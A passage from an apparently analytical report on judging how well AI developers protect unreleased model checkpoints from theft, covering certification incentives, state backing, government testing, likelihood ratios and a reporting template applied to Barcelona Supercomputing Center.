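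Organisations can also learn to satisfy whatever assessors measure. Mitch and colleagues warn that government rules can encourage a "checklist mentality", in which companies do the minimum. This would make a certificate less informative over time. If ministries bought only from certified developers, the share of well-protected developers with a certificate might rise from 80% to 95%, and the share of other developers with one from 40% to 85%. The ratio of the two shares would then fall from 2 to about 1.1. A certificate that SK Telecom obtains because the commission ordered it to will also be weak evidence, though the work needed to obtain it may well improve the network.

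An assessor can reduce this effect by preferring evidence that a poorly protected developer would struggle to produce, such as the result of an unannounced attempt to steal a checkpoint. A policy document is weaker evidence because such a developer can easily write one, and has more examples to copy as other companies publish theirs.

### Whether state backing helps

Several writers argue that companies cannot resist foreign intelligence services without government help. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that companies lack the government's tools, legal powers and resources. Arnold's *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) calls for government-audited data centres and federal vetting of staff who work on the riskiest models. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national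 effort to reach the top of RAND's security scale.

All three writers write about American AI, whose leading developers are private. State help is separate from state backing, since OpenAI could receive a classified briefing while remaining private, and a publicly owned laboratory might never receive one. The writers' arguments therefore support the claim that certain kinds of state help are valuable, but not that state-backed developers are more secure. The most detailed evidence comes from Mitch and colleagues, who conducted 17 interviews with people from the American government, the AI industry and the security field.

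Of the help a government can give, intelligence would be the hardest for a company to buy. A government may know which methods a foreign service is using against AI laboratories, and a laboratory with that information could direct its security budget against them. But interviewees told Mitch and colleagues that the information they received was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that they had to deal with a confusing number of agencies. One said that officials shared too much technical detail that companies could find for themselves and too little analysis to guide executives.

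Governments can also check people's backgrounds more thoroughly than employers can, but Mitch and colleagues describe several limits in the American system. Full security clearances are available only to citizens, while AI research relies heavily on people from abroad. The agency that handles clearances already has a substantial backlog. Many checks look for links to terrorism or espionage, so they may miss an employee who is careless or short of money. A lighter check could cover foreign staff, but the agency would need new legal powers to do it.

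The case for government testing is stronger. Commercial testers typically spend two or three months on an engagement, according to Mitch and colleagues, whereas a team from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, spent eight months on one federal body. Some government teams can also use classified intelligence to imitate foreign services. However, these teams are short of staff, and CISA's lost people in early 2025. The eight-month test also weakens the case for state backing, because the testers compromised the federal body's network.

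The arguments that state backing weakens security rest on evidence about public bodies in general rather than AI developers. One argument is that official salary scales make it hard to compete with commercial laboratories for experienced security engineers. Britain's National Audit Office found many government security posts vacant, and Mitch and colleagues report chronic staffing and retention problems in American government red teams. Both findings are consistent with the argument, but neither shows that pay is the cause. SK Telecom and G42 are companies, so official salary scales probably don't apply to them.

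Shared facilities are a more concrete problem for Barcelona, because other researchers also use MareNostrum 5 and their accounts could be stolen. Stolen identities disrupted CNRS's joint units, for example. But commercial laboratories also share facilities when they rent computers from cloud providers, and attackers reached Fireworks through a cloud provider. It is therefore useful to compare how well MareNostrum 5 separates its users with how well a particular cloud separates its customers.

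Public bodies may also buy security more slowly, because they have to advertise larger contracts and wait for bids. UKRI's August 2026 notice about monitoring, for example, came before any tender. Delay matters most when a new threat needs a quick response, and less for guards or door locks, or when an existing contract covers the gap.

State selection shouldn't be treated as approval of a company's security. South Korea's science ministry chose SK Telecom for the national model programme the month after publishing the findings on the company's breach. The ministry may have had good reasons for its choice, but they can't have included a clean security record.

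The label "state-backed" should therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1. Specific help or hindrance can have its own ratio once the assessor confirms it. If a developer could show that a government team had tried and failed to steal a checkpoint in the past year, a ratio of 3 might be fair, which would raise an estimate of 20% to 43%. A confirmed vacancy at the head of the security team would lower the estimate, whoever owned the developer.

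### Reporting the result

A report should give readers what they need to disagree with it. A template with four entries is enough for this. The example below fills it in for Barcelona, again with illustrative ratios.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The internal ALIA checkpoints that Barcelona Supercomputing Center stores for its own use would resist an OC2 attacker in November 2026. |
| Confidence | 58%, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Low confidence, because the result rests mainly on one certificate. |
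| What is missing | Confirmation that the centre renewed its ENS certificate; whether the scope includes the checkpoint storage; a search of Spanish and Catalan audit reports; a list of partners with access. |
| What would change it | A renewal at the medium category would raise the estimate to about 68%. An audit finding of uncontrolled copies would lower it to about 35%. |

The 58% comes from a starting estimate of 50%, a ratio of 1.3 for the certificate (reduced from 1.4 because the renewal is unconfirmed) and a ratio of 1.05 for the absence of a disclosed breach. The range comes from varying the starting estimate from 35% to 65% and the combined ratio from 1 to 1.6. The last row is based on assumed ratios of 2 for a medium certificate and 0.4 for the adverse audit. If these numbers are included in a note, a reader who thinks 50% is too generous can substitute another figure and quickly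 recalculate the result.

Probability and confidence need separate entries. An assessor who knows nothing about a laboratory might estimate 50%, and so might one who has read a favorable audit and a report of a serious breach. New evidence is less likely to change the second estimate. One workable rule is to call confidence high if the plausible range stays within 10 percentage points of the estimate, medium if it stays within 20, and low otherwise. By this rule, the 34% in the first example is also a low-confidence result.

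A report comparing two developers should fill in the template for each with the same asset, attacker and date, then state whether their ranking passed the test. "We could not rank them" is a legitimate result. A ministry can act on it by asking both developers for the missing documents, which is better than choosing a partner based on a difference the evidence doesn't support.
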